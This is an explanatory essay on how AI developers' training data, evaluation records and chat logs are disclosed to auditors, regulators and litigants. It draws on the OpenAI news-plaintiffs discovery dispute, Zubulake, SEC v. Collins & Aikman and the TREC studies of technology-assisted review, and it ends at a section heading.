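# Designing disclosure of AI training and deployment records that outsiders can use

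## The records, the people who ask for them, and the terms of discovery

A company that develops an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps records of the data it trained the system on, the tests it ran, and what the system wrote to its users. Outsiders now obtain some of these records through lawsuits, audits and laws that require publication. How much they learn depends heavily on how the company organised the records, what it removed, and whether outsiders can search what is left.

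In December 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, handed 20 million ChatGPT conversations to a group of news organisations, including The New York Times, that are suing it for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. But OpenAI had first put the conversations through an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions, according to the plaintiffs' later motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In a letter that MediaPost quoted, they alleged that some of the redactions covered the web addresses of their own sites and articles, which are obvious search terms for a newspaper. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less. A trustworthy count of the conversations that reproduced an article would have been more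 useful to the news organisations than that first delivery.

### Three kinds of record

The first kind is training data. One item is usually a document, such as the text of a web page, a chapter of a book or a file of computer code, perhaps with the address it came from and the date of collection. Cleaning can strip out the address or copyright notice that an outsider would look for. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) puts the training text of a large modern model at the equivalent of a billion books, which would take about 2.7 million years to read at one book a day.

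Evaluation records come from testing. When a developer reports that a model scored 80% on a test, each attempt should have an evaluation transcript that records the task, the steps the model took (including any commands it ran), its final answer and the grade. These collections are much smaller. A test of 500 tasks with ten attempts at each produces 5,000 transcripts. But a transcript can be very long if the model spent hours working on a piece of software, so a team of auditors may not be able to read all 5,000.

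Logs record the prompts, answers, times and safety flags from a system in use. In the ChatGPT case, each log is a whole conversation with several prompts and answers, according to an OpenAI filing quoted in *OpenAI slams court order*. The judge put the number of consumer logs OpenAI retains at "tens of billions", as eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports. The 20 million conversations are therefore at most about a tenth of one percent of the total. Interpreting logs also requires knowing what their fields mean. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told them that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs.

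### Who asks, and what they need to find out

An auditor checks a claim. Cen and Alur (2024) describe an audit in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* as a systematic assessment of a system or organisation, often against criteria that the auditor sets beforehand. They distinguish internal auditors, who work for the company, from external auditors, whom the company hires, and from third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests. The auditor wants to see the requests, the answers and the rule for counting a refusal, and would also like to try new requests. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at minimum have black-box access, which means being able to put questions to the system and observe the answers without seeing its inner workings. They accept that this access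 cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. To answer those questions, the auditor still has to ask for records.

Regulators check compliance with rules that usually cover everything a company did. If the law requires a developer to license its data, a hundred properly licensed datasets prove little about any others. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, think it is difficult for regulators to verify that a developer licensed everything, and expect that they may have to rely on complaints from data owners.

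A harmed person needs to reconstruct one event, and the record of it may be only a few lines long. Cen and colleagues discuss a visa applicant in Canada whose case depended partly on Chinook, a program that displays applicants' details to immigration officers in spreadsheet form. The applicant's lawyers wanted the spreadsheets, the officers' working notes and a risk indicator. The spreadsheets were deleted daily and were already gone, and the court did not consider the notes or the indicator relevant. Even extensive general material about Chinook would not have replaced the row that the officer saw that day.

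The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, will soon strengthen the legal position of some harmed people. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Once a claimant has shown enough to make a claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant may rebut this. Courts can also require evidence to be presented in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner", provided that the cost and effort are proportionate. This power is unusual because it concerns whether a person can use the evidence. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help with a refused visa.

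Finally, a rights holder, such as a novelist or a newspaper, looks for one work or one catalogue in an enormous collection. The work may appear as an excerpt, as a copy on somebody else's website, or without its title, so the rights holder depends on the search tool more than any other requester does.

### Discovery, and how to judge a search

In the United States the main route to a company's internal records is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence it holds. The requesting party asks for records and the producing party holds them and hands them over. Judges consider relevance, meaning whether the evidence bears on the disputed claim, and proportionality, meaning whether its value to the case justifies the burden of producing it. (Older procedural rules govern the form in which a party hands records over.)

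Cen and colleagues use the term "privatization of proof" for a problem that arises when a private company controls the evidence. The company can demand that the requesting party justify its request, and that party often cannot do so without the records it is requesting. They acknowledge that lawsuits have always had some of this problem, but argue that AI makes it worse because the companies also hold most of the expertise and computing power that an outsider would need to build a case some other way.

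Two safeguards come up whenever the records concern other people. A protective order is a court order that limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Under the strictest version, "attorneys' eyes only", the newspapers' lawyers can read a conversation but the newspapers' staff generally cannot. De-identification removes or masks details that could reveal who a record is about. OpenAI objected that whole conversations expose far more than single answers do. This seems right, and it is a reason for particular care with logs. eWeek reported that the judge nonetheless found the two safeguards together adequate.

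De-identification makes records harder to search, and recall and precision measure the effect. Recall is the share of all relevant records that a search finds. Precision is the share of the records it returns that are relevant. Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations reproduce an article from a newspaper, and a search returns 25 conversations, including 15 of those 20. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. If the search relied on the newspaper's name and a redaction tool had masked it in five of those 15, the search would find only ten, and recall would drop to 50%.

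The newspaper can work out precision by reading the 25 results. Recall is harder to measure because the missed conversations are among the 975 that the search did not return. Someone could read all 975, but nobody could read the rest of a set of 20 million. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims. The judge did not accept this, but even on that figure, 2,000 conversations would be relevant. A search with 75% recall would miss 500 of them, or roughly one in every 40,000 conversations it did not return. A random check of 10,000 of those would find none of the missed conversations more than three times out of four, and the searcher might wrongly conclude that the search had found everything relevant.

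### Levels of disclosure

Some questions can be answered without the records themselves. Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about training data into levels and identify the minimum level each purpose needs. Level 1 is documentation, which has two parts, and level 2 is access to the data, which has three. Their scheme is part of a wider criticism of transparency laws, which they think have gaps in specification, enforcement and effect.

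| Level | What the outsider gets | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | A description of the data's size, sources and processing, and whether they include personal or copyrighted material | Does the developer report using personal data? What did it do to improve quality? |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | A description of who collected and labelled the data, and of licences, consent and pay | Does the developer report having licences? How did it treat the workers who labelled the data? |
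| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Is this book in there? Is my name? Are the questions from this test? |
| 2b. Subset access | Some of the data | If the sample is random and large enough, how well do the data represent a given group? |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for one or more stages of development | The questions about content above, without relying on the developer's description |

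The big step is from level 1b to level 2a. At level 1, outsiders read what the developer chose to write. A statement that the training data "include copyrighted works" is true of nearly every large model, so novelists can't use it to find out whether their own books were included. Membership access would let them check, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that mandates it.

A yes-or-no answer about whether a text appears in the data works well for a long, distinctive text but badly for a short one, since a common sentence could have come from anywhere. Searches for keywords or approximate matches help, but someone has to decide how close a match must be to count. Unless outsiders run the search on the real data themselves, they also have to trust the developer when the answer is "no".

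The novelist could learn something by testing the model instead of seeking records, but the test would not prove whether a text was in the training data. Shen and colleagues note that a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it. They also cite work in which models produced, word for word, specific passages that were not in their training data.

Shen and colleagues also apply precision and recall to the disclosures. Here precision measures whether the developer used the data it disclosed, and recall measures whether it disclosed all the data it used. An outsider can test precision to some extent, for instance by comparing the probability the model assigns to the disclosed text with the probability it assigns to text from outside the training set. Recall is again harder to test, because the outsider would first have to guess what is missing.

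A higher level of access does not necessarily include everything available at the levels below it. Full access gives an outsider the text, but the text of a web page does not show whether anyone consented to its use or how much the person who labelled it earned. A regulator interested in working conditions would learn more from the contracts than from a copy of the whole dataset.

### Seven asymmetries, and trading one kind of access for another

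The levels deal only with training data. Cen and colleagues cover the whole dispute and list seven things that a developer typically has and the other side lacks. Four of them are things to examine: the model, the data, the documentation and the logs. A person with access to the model can test it on inputs of their choice. The data include benchmark data and human feedback as well as pretraining text. Documentation shows why the developer made its design decisions, which is very hard to infer from outside, and companies guard it closely for the same reason. Logs show how the system behaved with real users.

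The other three determine whether a person can use the first four. Expertise matters even before any records arrive, because a party that does not know how a system works will struggle to write a precise request or to challenge a technical excuse. Compute, meaning processing power, limits which analyses are feasible. A newspaper with a complete copy of the training data can do very little with it if it has no machines to search it on. Infrastructure is the software and tooling that developers have built for their own work. Debates about access tend to neglect these three, and Cen and colleagues are right to emphasize them.

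More hopefully, they observe that one form of access can often stand in for another. In their example, a publisher has caught a model reproducing its paywalled articles, and the developer replies that the model merely predicted ordinary journalistic language. One way to test this is to query several models of similar size, some released before an article came out and some after. If only the later ones can produce the article, ordinary prediction is a poor explanation. If the developer has retired the older models and running them again would be very expensive, it could offer a search of the training data instead, by web address or by n-gram (a run of n consecutive words). This would give the publisher different evidence on the same question.

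Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges to decide when a swap is fair. First, the request fails if the requesting party could already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the producing party has. Second, the judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the producing party, and compares this ratio with that of a baseline, the least access that would reproduce the basic elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high. Third, the producing party may offer an alternative, which must be functionally equivalent for what the requesting party wants to prove and must not lower the ratio.

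Some invented numbers show how the second step works. Suppose the baseline, querying the models, has a benefit of 10 and a risk of 2, for a ratio of 5. Searching the training data has a benefit of 18 and a risk of 3, so its ratio is 6 and it passes. A full copy of the data has a benefit of 20 and a risk of 10, so its ratio is 2 and it fails, even though it is the most informative of the three.

It is unclear where a judge would get such numbers. Cen and colleagues measure benefit by what the requester would have to spend to obtain equivalent access independently, because nobody can know in advance how much a record will prove. But a dataset can be very expensive to rebuild and still provide little evidence about the claim at hand. The comparison is probably more useful for making both sides argue about specific alternatives than as a calculation.

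The records themselves also limit substitution. Cen and colleagues would use user logs to show how widely a model has spread an article, not to prove that the article was in the training data. A deleted spreadsheet may have no substitute. A producing party may well prefer to offer access that is safer for itself and more laborious for the other side. A large newspaper with hired engineers may tolerate this, but a search tool that takes weeks to learn may be unusable for one person with one lawyer.

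## Document dumping and the rules on how evidence is handed over

A party that has to hand over damaging records can bury them among harmless ones. Lawyers call this a document dump, and the practice is older than electronic records. In 1977 a committee of the American Bar Association described litigants who deliberately mixed critical documents with others to hide their significance. The federal rules changed in 1980 to stop this, as the New York federal judge Shira Scheindlin (2009) recounts in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corp*. Since then a party has had to either produce documents "as they are kept in the usual course of business" or organise and label them to match the categories in the request.

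Email made collections of evidence much larger, and some emails were stored only on media that were expensive to read. Judge Scheindlin ruled on that expense in 2003 and on a dump of more than ten million pages in 2009.

### The backup tapes in Zubulake

Laura Zubulake, a senior salesperson at the bank UBS, sued it for sex discrimination and retaliation. She alleged that her manager had belittled and excluded her and that UBS fired her after she complained to the federal employment regulator. She asked for all communications about her among UBS employees, and later narrowed the request to five named people and about two and a half years. UBS produced roughly 100 pages of email and insisted that this was everything. The production was clearly incomplete, because Zubulake had about 450 pages of her own.

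*Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003) describes three places where UBS stored email: current mail on servers, certain traders' correspondence with outsiders on optical disks, and the rest on backup tapes. Staff could search the disks by sender, date or any word. Each tape held a snapshot of a whole server, so to read one person's mail, staff had to restore the snapshot to a hard drive, extract that person's file and convert it for an ordinary email program. This took about five days per tape. UBS estimated the cost at $175,000, excluding lawyers' time, and wanted Zubulake, the plaintiff, to pay it.

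Normally the producing party pays. Scheindlin held that a court should consider shifting the cost only when data are inaccessible, meaning that they must be restored or reconstructed before use. UBS therefore had to search its servers and optical disks at its own expense. For the tapes, she set out seven factors for deciding whether to shift the cost, roughly in order of importance, to replace an earlier eight-factor test. In every reported case that had applied the earlier test, the requesting party had paid. She thought this was largely because courts had assumed, without looking, that a search would find little.

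So the judge ordered UBS to restore, at its own expense, any five tapes that Zubulake chose, and to report the time, cost and results. Zubulake chose tapes of her manager's email from May to September 2001, the months around her complaint. They held 8,344 emails, or 6,203 without duplicates. A contractor searched for "Laura", "Zubulake" and "LZ" and found 1,541 emails, of which UBS considered about 600 responsive to the request. The precision of the search was therefore about 39%. Its recall is unknown, and it would have missed an email that referred to her only as "she".

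Zubulake's lawyers picked out 68 of the 600. In one, her manager suggested to a colleague how to word a complaint about Zubulake. The colleague sent him the complaint a few hours later in exactly those words, and he later denied in sworn testimony that he had solicited it. The suggestion survived only on tape. But none of the 68 emails linked his hostility to her sex, and this affected the result. Scheindlin's July 2003 opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* applied the factors as follows:

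| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. How specifically the request targets relevant information | Against shifting the cost: the request was narrow and the sample produced relevant email |
| 2. Whether the information is available elsewhere | Slightly against: hundreds of emails were only on the tapes |
| 3. Cost compared with the amount in dispute | Against: about $166,000 in a case potentially worth millions |
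| 4. Cost compared with each party's resources | Against: UBS was far richer, though Zubulake could perhaps pay something |
| 5. Each party's ability and incentive to control costs | Neutral |
| 6. Importance of the issues | Neutral: discrimination matters, but the claim was not novel |
| 7. Who benefits from the information | For: mainly Zubulake |

UBS had to pay 75% of the cost of restoring and searching the remaining 72 tapes, and Zubulake 25%. UBS also had to pay the full cost of its lawyers' review, because it alone decided how thorough the review would be and whom to hire for it. Zubulake's projected share of the combined cost was about $41,500 of nearly $274,000, or 15%.

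The sample was a good guide to cost, since each tape takes about as much work as another, but it was less reliable about what the other tapes contained. Scheindlin presumed that the 68 emails were "reasonably representative" of all the tapes, but Zubulake had chosen the months she expected to hold the most useful emails. A sample chosen this way can show that a collection holds something useful, but estimating how often something happens, such as a chatbot reproducing an article, requires a random sample. Sampling also doesn't help when records are gone. Zubulake sought sanctions because UBS had failed to preserve backup tapes, and in October 2003 Scheindlin held that it had had a duty to preserve them.

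### Ten million pages in Collins & Aikman

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, accused the car-parts supplier Collins & Aikman of inflating its profits, partly through sham rebates from its suppliers. David Stockman, the company's former chief executive and a defendant in the case, made 54 requests for documents, including 25 for those that supported particular allegations against him.

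The SEC answered that it kept no collection on any of those subjects. It gave him its whole investigative file except privileged documents, and said he could search it as well as the SEC could. The file held 1.7 million documents, or 10.6 million pages, in 36 databases that did not correspond to his requests. Many of the databases used different conventions for metadata (data describing each record, such as its date and author). At one page a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 88 years to read the file.

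Meanwhile the SEC's lead lawyer had already sorted documents into about 175 folders, many of which matched the allegations. The SEC refused to hand them over and made two arguments. It first claimed that the folders were work product, the material a lawyer prepares for a case, which the other side usually cannot demand. Scheindlin replied that they were organised by fact, and that the SEC had already disclosed its version of the facts in its complaint. Even if the folders had some protection, Stockman needed them and could not find the same documents without undue hardship. Keyword searching was a poor substitute. She cited a study in which it located only 57% of the known relevant documents. (The next section takes up later tests of search software.)

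The SEC also argued that it had produced the file as it kept it in the usual course of business. Scheindlin thought this option made sense only for organisations whose work is routine enough to give them a reason to keep records in order. An investigation gathers material from many sources, and the material from this one had ended up in "large disorderly databases". The SEC therefore had to organise the documents by request, which its lawyer had apparently done already. Scheindlin ordered the SEC to produce the folders wherever they made up the complete set for a request, along with any responsive documents among about 1,500 that an accountant had tagged under 45 labels.

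Her reasoning applies well to AI companies, which also sort their records. If a developer has already flagged the conversations in which its model may have reproduced news articles, it seems unfair to make a newspaper find them again among millions. The developer's work-product argument would also be weaker than the SEC's if engineers had applied the flags for ordinary business reasons. But the SEC had brought the case and was supposed to have evidence for its allegations. A defendant's lawyers may reveal more of their strategy if they hand over documents they collected for their own arguments.

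The folders were also limited to what the SEC believed supported its allegations. Anything that helped Stockman was probably still somewhere in the 10.6 million pages.

### Proportionality and the producing party's case

Some of Stockman's own requests were unreasonable. Request 43 sought all documents about "accounting for rebates", in any industry and from any period. The SEC objected that it would have to search the email of hundreds of lawyers and accountants, and Scheindlin told Stockman to revise the request. But she rejected the SEC's refusal to search any of its email, and told both sides to agree on search terms and consider trying them on part of the collection.

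Proportionality is now part of the definition of what a party may obtain at all. Under Rule 26(b)(1), in the text that the University of Iowa publishes as *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, judges consider:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount in controversy
- the parties' relative access to the relevant information
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
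- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit.

The third factor dates from 2015. The drafting committee, whose note is in EDRM's *Rule 26*, was thinking of cases in which an individual has very little information and the opponent has vast amounts. The party with more information then bears the heavier burden, "and properly so". AI developers will usually be that party. The committee added that a party's wealth does not justify unlimited requests to it, and that courts should not let discovery become a war of attrition against either side.

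A producing party must justify a claim that a request is disproportionate. To exclude a source as too burdensome or costly to reach, it must show why under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), and a judge may still order production for good cause. Cen and colleagues list cost and technical difficulty among the recurring arguments in AI cases, including the newspapers' case against OpenAI. The costs can be real. In Zubulake, 39% of the projected total was for lawyers and paralegals to check the emails for privileged material, such as confidential legal advice, before the other side saw them.

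A party that withholds privileged material must still describe it well enough for others to assess the claim of privilege. The SEC listed 29 documents that it said reflected internal deliberations. Judge Scheindlin found the list inadequate because it gave little beyond each document's type, the people involved and the subject, and she asked to inspect the documents herself.

Training text from the public web should contain very little privileged material. Chat logs are more likely to need a privacy review, as OpenAI's redactions illustrate. If a court followed Zubulake, the developer would probably pay for that review, because live logs are accessible and the producing party pays to review accessible data.

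Sampling can reduce these costs, but only if the parties agree on the method. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2025), a law firm's digest, describes a Pennsylvania dispute between a roofing company and the defendants it sued. The defendants' search terms matched over 100,000 records, while the company's matched about 2,000. The judge ordered the lawyers to meet in person and design a sampling test. They then filed competing motions about who would pay, who would review the sample and what would happen to the irrelevant records.

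### "As kept" and "usable"

The 1980 rule is now Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i). In 2006 the drafters added (E)(ii), which covers the form of electronic records. If the request does not specify a form, the producing party must use the one in which it ordinarily maintains the records or one that is "reasonably usable". The first provision deals with disorganised records, such as a million searchable files in random order, and the second with records that are hard to use in the form supplied, such as a well-organised archive that opens only in the company's own software.

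According to the drafters' notes, in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*, a party that keeps records in searchable form should not produce them in a form that makes them unsearchable or significantly harder to search. But the "or" in (E)(ii) lets a company produce records in the form in which it keeps them, which may be useless to anyone else. The drafters acknowledged this problem for data that only obsolete systems can read.

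AI training data can present the same difficulty without being obsolete. Before training, developers commonly convert text into sequences of numbers, one for each token. A developer could hand over those files and argue that this is how it keeps the data, but a novelist could not search them for a sentence without the software that turns the numbers back into words. The novelist would have a reasonable reply, because Rule 34(a) provides for the producing party to translate data into a usable form "if necessary", and the drafters expected that party to give some technical help. Specifying searchable text in the original request would be safer.

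Courts disagree about whether the organising requirement in (E)(i) covers electronic records, and a minority think it does not. *Rule 34(b)(2)(E)(i) “Documents” Do Not Include ESI* (2014) summarises an influential New Mexico decision that took the minority view ("ESI" is electronically stored information). An Illinois judge agreed in 2024, reasoning that electronic records are generally searchable and paper is not. Producing parties like this view. In one case that Sidley reports, the defendants called matching documents to requests a "meaningless exercise in busy-work" because they had supplied searchable files.

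Most courts apply both provisions. In July 2025 another Illinois judge ordered the defendants in a trade-secrets case to match their electronic production to the requests. He reasoned that the drafters wanted electronic records to have the same protection against obstruction that paper already had.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems. Berman (2025), in *Document Correlation*, argues that good metadata largely settle it, since a recipient who can sort by folder, date, sender and custodian (the person whose files a record came from) can see how the records were kept. Berman discusses an October 2025 decision in Maryland about more than 75,000 pages from a former employee's devices. The judge found that searchable pages with metadata from one known custodian were sufficient under either view, except for some spreadsheets containing financial models for particular clients. The contents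 of these spreadsheets did not always show which client they were for, so the employee had to supply either their folder locations or the specific questions they answered.

Which metadata matter depends on the record. In *Money Mailer LLC v. Wade Brewer* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington relied on earlier reasoning that people find a file by its name and path, but an email by its date, sender, recipient and subject. Berman's solution seems right for ordinary office records, but it only works if the useful fields exist.

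### What a structured production contains

Parties usually agree on the fields and formats beforehand in a written protocol. A detailed recent example is the 20-page *Order on ESI Protocol* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), which both sides agreed to in a lawsuit about the insurer UnitedHealth's use of AI.

Each page image gets a unique identifier called a Bates number, with a fixed prefix and ten digits. Each document comes with a file of its text. The recipient's review software matches images to text using a load file, essentially a large table with one row per document, which also lists the metadata. Emails stay linked to their attachments as a "family". Spreadsheets arrive in their original format because an image would lose the formulas. The producing party may remove exact duplicates, but it must make a reasonable effort to list everyone who had a copy. Software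 detects these duplicates by computing a short code (a hash) from each file's contents.

Several of these provisions help the recipient notice gaps. The producing party must note any skipped Bates numbers in a cover letter or log. It can put a placeholder where it has withheld one document from a family, and it must list most privileged documents in a sortable log. It may not redact text merely because it considers the text irrelevant. When it proposes search terms, it must disclose how many documents each term matches and the total number of documents before and after the search. If it uses machine learning to exclude documents, it must disclose the method, any recall target and the test results.

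A court might not order this much. In the Illinois trade-secrets case, the defendants wanted to know how the plaintiff had searched its own files. The judge refused because they had not proved a specific deficiency in what the plaintiff produced, although he did order a new search. A recipient will often find that hard to prove without knowing how the search worked, so it is better to get the information by agreement at the start. The parties cannot always agree. In an antitrust case over medical payments, they exchanged drafts around two conferences in May and June 2026 and still filed competing versions, according to their *Joint Statement re Order Regarding Production of Electronically Stored Information* (2026).

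### From emails to chat logs and training text

Here are three invented records as rows in a load file. A real row would have more fields, such as an email's subject and a link to the text.

| Record | Identifier | Author | Recipient | Time | Location | Custodian | Linked records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | ACME0000004512 | Dana Lee | Sam Ortiz | 3 March 2025, 14:02 | Inbox/Filter tests | Sam Ortiz | Attachment at ACME0000004514 |
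| Chat log, one prompt and answer | LOG0000081730 | User 7731 | Model version 3.2 | 3 March 2025, 14:02 | Conversation 209, turn 3 | None | Turns 1, 2 and 4; uploaded file 88 |
| Web page in training data | DOC0009120046 | Often blank | None | Collected May 2023; date of writing often unknown | Web address, if kept | None | Usually none |

A chat log is fairly similar to an email because it has a time, a sequence and something like an author, and a conversation resembles an email thread. The row should also include the text of the prompt and answer, any safety flags, and any hidden instructions the company gave the model. The version number matters because a different version might have answered differently. Uploaded files and web pages that the model consulted need explicit links. Under the Minnesota protocol, a document that an email only links to does not count as part of the email's family,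 and a similar rule for chat logs could separate an answer from the article it was summarising.

The lack of an identifiable custodian is a bigger problem. Zubulake could limit her search of a bank's email to five people because she knew who had dealt with her. Someone who wants the record of their own conversations can narrow the search with an account number. A newspaper has to search the text of everybody's conversations, because any of the chatbot's users might have asked for one of its articles.

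The comparison mostly fails for training data. A crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) may have collected billions of pages for one team, so sorting them by custodian would achieve nothing. The web address is the closest thing to a folder, but it identifies the site that hosted the page, which may have copied the text from somewhere else. The collection date shows only that the page existed by then. Developers also remove duplicates before training, and unless they record where the discarded copies came from, a publisher may find its article listed only under the address of a site that copied it.

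The Minnesota protocol has a separate procedure for databases, which may suit AI records better than its procedure for documents. The parties try to agree on a set of queries, and the producing party runs them and exports the results as a table. The recipient can then ask what the fields and codes mean or request specific data. This works well for logs, which can be queried by month, model version or safety flag, but less well for training data, where most useful queries would have to match passages of text.

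## The tests of technology-assisted review

Lawyers usually search large collections by keyword, and they tend to overestimate how much they find. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Across 51 requests, they found an average of 20%, according to *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020). Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may explain their confidence, since they never saw the relevant documents they had missed.

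The main alternative is technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from human judgments on some of the documents. Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist, did much of the research on it. They also own the trademark on continuous active learning, the method they found most effective.

### How continuous active learning works

1. Someone supplies at least one relevant document. It can come from a keyword search, or a lawyer can make one up.
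2. The software breaks every document into features, such as words or fragments of words. It fits a model that estimates how strongly each feature points towards relevance, and uses the model to rank the whole collection.
3. Reviewers read the highest-ranked documents that nobody has read yet and mark each one relevant or not.
4. The software refits the model to all the judgments so far and ranks the remaining documents again.
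5. Reviewers and software repeat steps 3 and 4 until they reach a stopping rule, for example when fewer than 5% of the documents are relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

In Zubulake, a search for the plaintiff's name would have missed an email that called her only "she". If several of the emails that reviewers marked relevant had also mentioned her manager and a complaint, the model would have given weight to those words too. It might then have ranked the "she" email high enough for someone to read it.

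Other kinds of TAR separate training from searching. In simple passive learning, the software usually learns from a random sample of documents and ranks the rest once, and reviewers then work through the ranking. Simple active learning trains the model on the documents it is least certain about. Both methods require someone to decide when the model has learned enough, and a bad decision can be expensive. Continuous active learning avoids this decision because the model keeps learning from every document reviewers read as they search for evidence.

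Some lawyers run a keyword search to shrink the collection before using TAR, and the losses from each step multiply. If the keywords catch 70% of the relevant documents, the software ranks 70% of those high enough to be read, and reviewers recognise 70% of the relevant ones they read, the final recall is only 34%.

### Manual and assisted review at TREC

The best-known evidence that TAR can outperform human reviewers comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event at which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compares search methods. Its Legal Track simulated discovery. In 2009 the organisers gave eleven teams an invented legal complaint, seven invented requests for documents, and 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron. No team took on more than four requests.

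Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared two of the teams with human reviewers. One was Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo, which used keyword searches followed by active learning. The other was H5, a company whose specialists wrote large numbers of very precise queries. (H5's method did not use machine learning, but Grossman and Cormack counted it as TAR.)

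The human reviewers were law students for some requests and professional review lawyers for others. They judged a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Teams could appeal any judgment they disagreed with to a senior lawyer assigned to that request, whose decision was final. The judgments after appeals became the standard for measuring both the teams and the reviewers' original decisions.

| Subject of the request | Assisted review: recall, precision | Manual review: recall, precision | Manual reviewers |
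|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" commodity deals | 77.8%, 91.2% | 75.6%, 5.0% | Students |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3%, 88.4% | 79.9%, 26.7% | Students |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5%, 69.2% | 25.2%, 12.5% | Professionals |
| Destroying or keeping documents (H5) | 76.2%, 84.4% | 36.9%, 25.5% | Professionals |
| Football and gambling | 76.1%, 90.7% | 79.0%, 89.0% | Professionals |
| Average | 76.7%, 84.7% | 59.3%, 31.7% | |

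The assisted teams' clearest advantage was in precision. The average difference in recall between them and the manual reviewers was not statistically significant, and the manual reviewers had higher recall on two requests, by about 13 percentage points on the accounting rule and 3 on football. But the assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Waterloo's four reviews took about 118 hours in total.

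Many of the manual reviewers' mistakes were simple. One professional marked an email irrelevant to the request about destroying documents even though its author mentioned shredding until 11 a.m. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two of the requests and considered only 4% debatable. But they made these classifications themselves, and one of them had led a competing team.

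Grossman and Cormack chose two teams out of eleven because those teams seemed most likely to beat manual review, which is an obvious objection to their result. To compensate, they multiplied their significance values by eleven, and the differences in precision remained highly significant. This supports the claim that TAR can do better than people, which is all their title claims, but it doesn't show that a typical TAR product will. In their 2020 chapter, they noted that most of the TAR methods at TREC gave inferior results.

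Courts have not always distinguished the two claims. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, quotes a Nevada judge who wrote in 2014 that studies show predictive coding, another name for TAR, to be "far more accurate" than human review. The Irish High Court attributed the averages in the table to "a further study" in addition to Grossman and Cormack's, although they come from the same article. Judge Denise Cote in New York was more careful, giving the ranges for both methods and observing that both fell well short of finding everything the parties might wish to see.

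### Choosing the training documents and the tool

In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (2014), Cormack and Grossman tested which training method works best. They simulated reviews on eight tasks, four from TREC and four from real legal matters. The collections held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.92% were relevant. The simulated reviewer repeated judgments that real reviewers had made earlier, including their mistakes.

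The researchers counted how many documents the reviewer had to read to reach 75% recall. Continuous active learning needed between 4,000 and 18,000. Simple passive learning with random training documents needed between 7,000 and 99,000, even when the researchers picked the best training set size in hindsight. With the same hindsight, simple active learning came close to the continuous method, but a poor choice of size could mean reading many more documents. On one task, it needed 7,000 documents with a training set of 5,000, and 237,000 with a training set of 2,000.

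Random training samples can bias the software against rare classes of relevant documents, the same problem that supporters of random training say hand-picked examples could cause. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, and more than a third of the time none of those would be relevant. The software might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

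Even continuous active learning can fail if it starts from a random sample. On the task where 0.25% of the documents were relevant, a random starting set of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones. The reviewer then had to read 637,000 documents to reach 75% recall, compared with 6,000 when the starting set came from a simple keyword search.

In a later study, *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues had ten experienced barristers review 169,000 documents with two tools. The documents came from a real case about accounting before the failure of a large Irish insurance company. One tool was that of Grossman and Cormack, who both co-wrote the study, and the other was a leading commercial product that the study does not name. The researchers merged 55 requests into ten groups, and the barristers reviewed each group once with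 each tool. They stopped when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

Grossman and Cormack's tool had higher precision in all ten groups and higher recall in all six for which the researchers could estimate it before the case settled. On average, finding a relevant document cost 44% as much as with the commercial tool. The difference probably had a lot to do with how the commercial tool chose documents. Only 70% of those it showed to reviewers were its top-ranked ones, while 20% had middling scores and 10% were random. (Its maker has since let users turn this off.)

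The study also shows that a stopping rule can't be evaluated without knowing which tool it was used with. For documents about the defendant's audit work, the barristers applied the same rule with two tools. They stopped after about 4,000 documents with one tool, with 78% recall, and after about 2,900 with the other, with 24% recall.

### Estimating what a review missed

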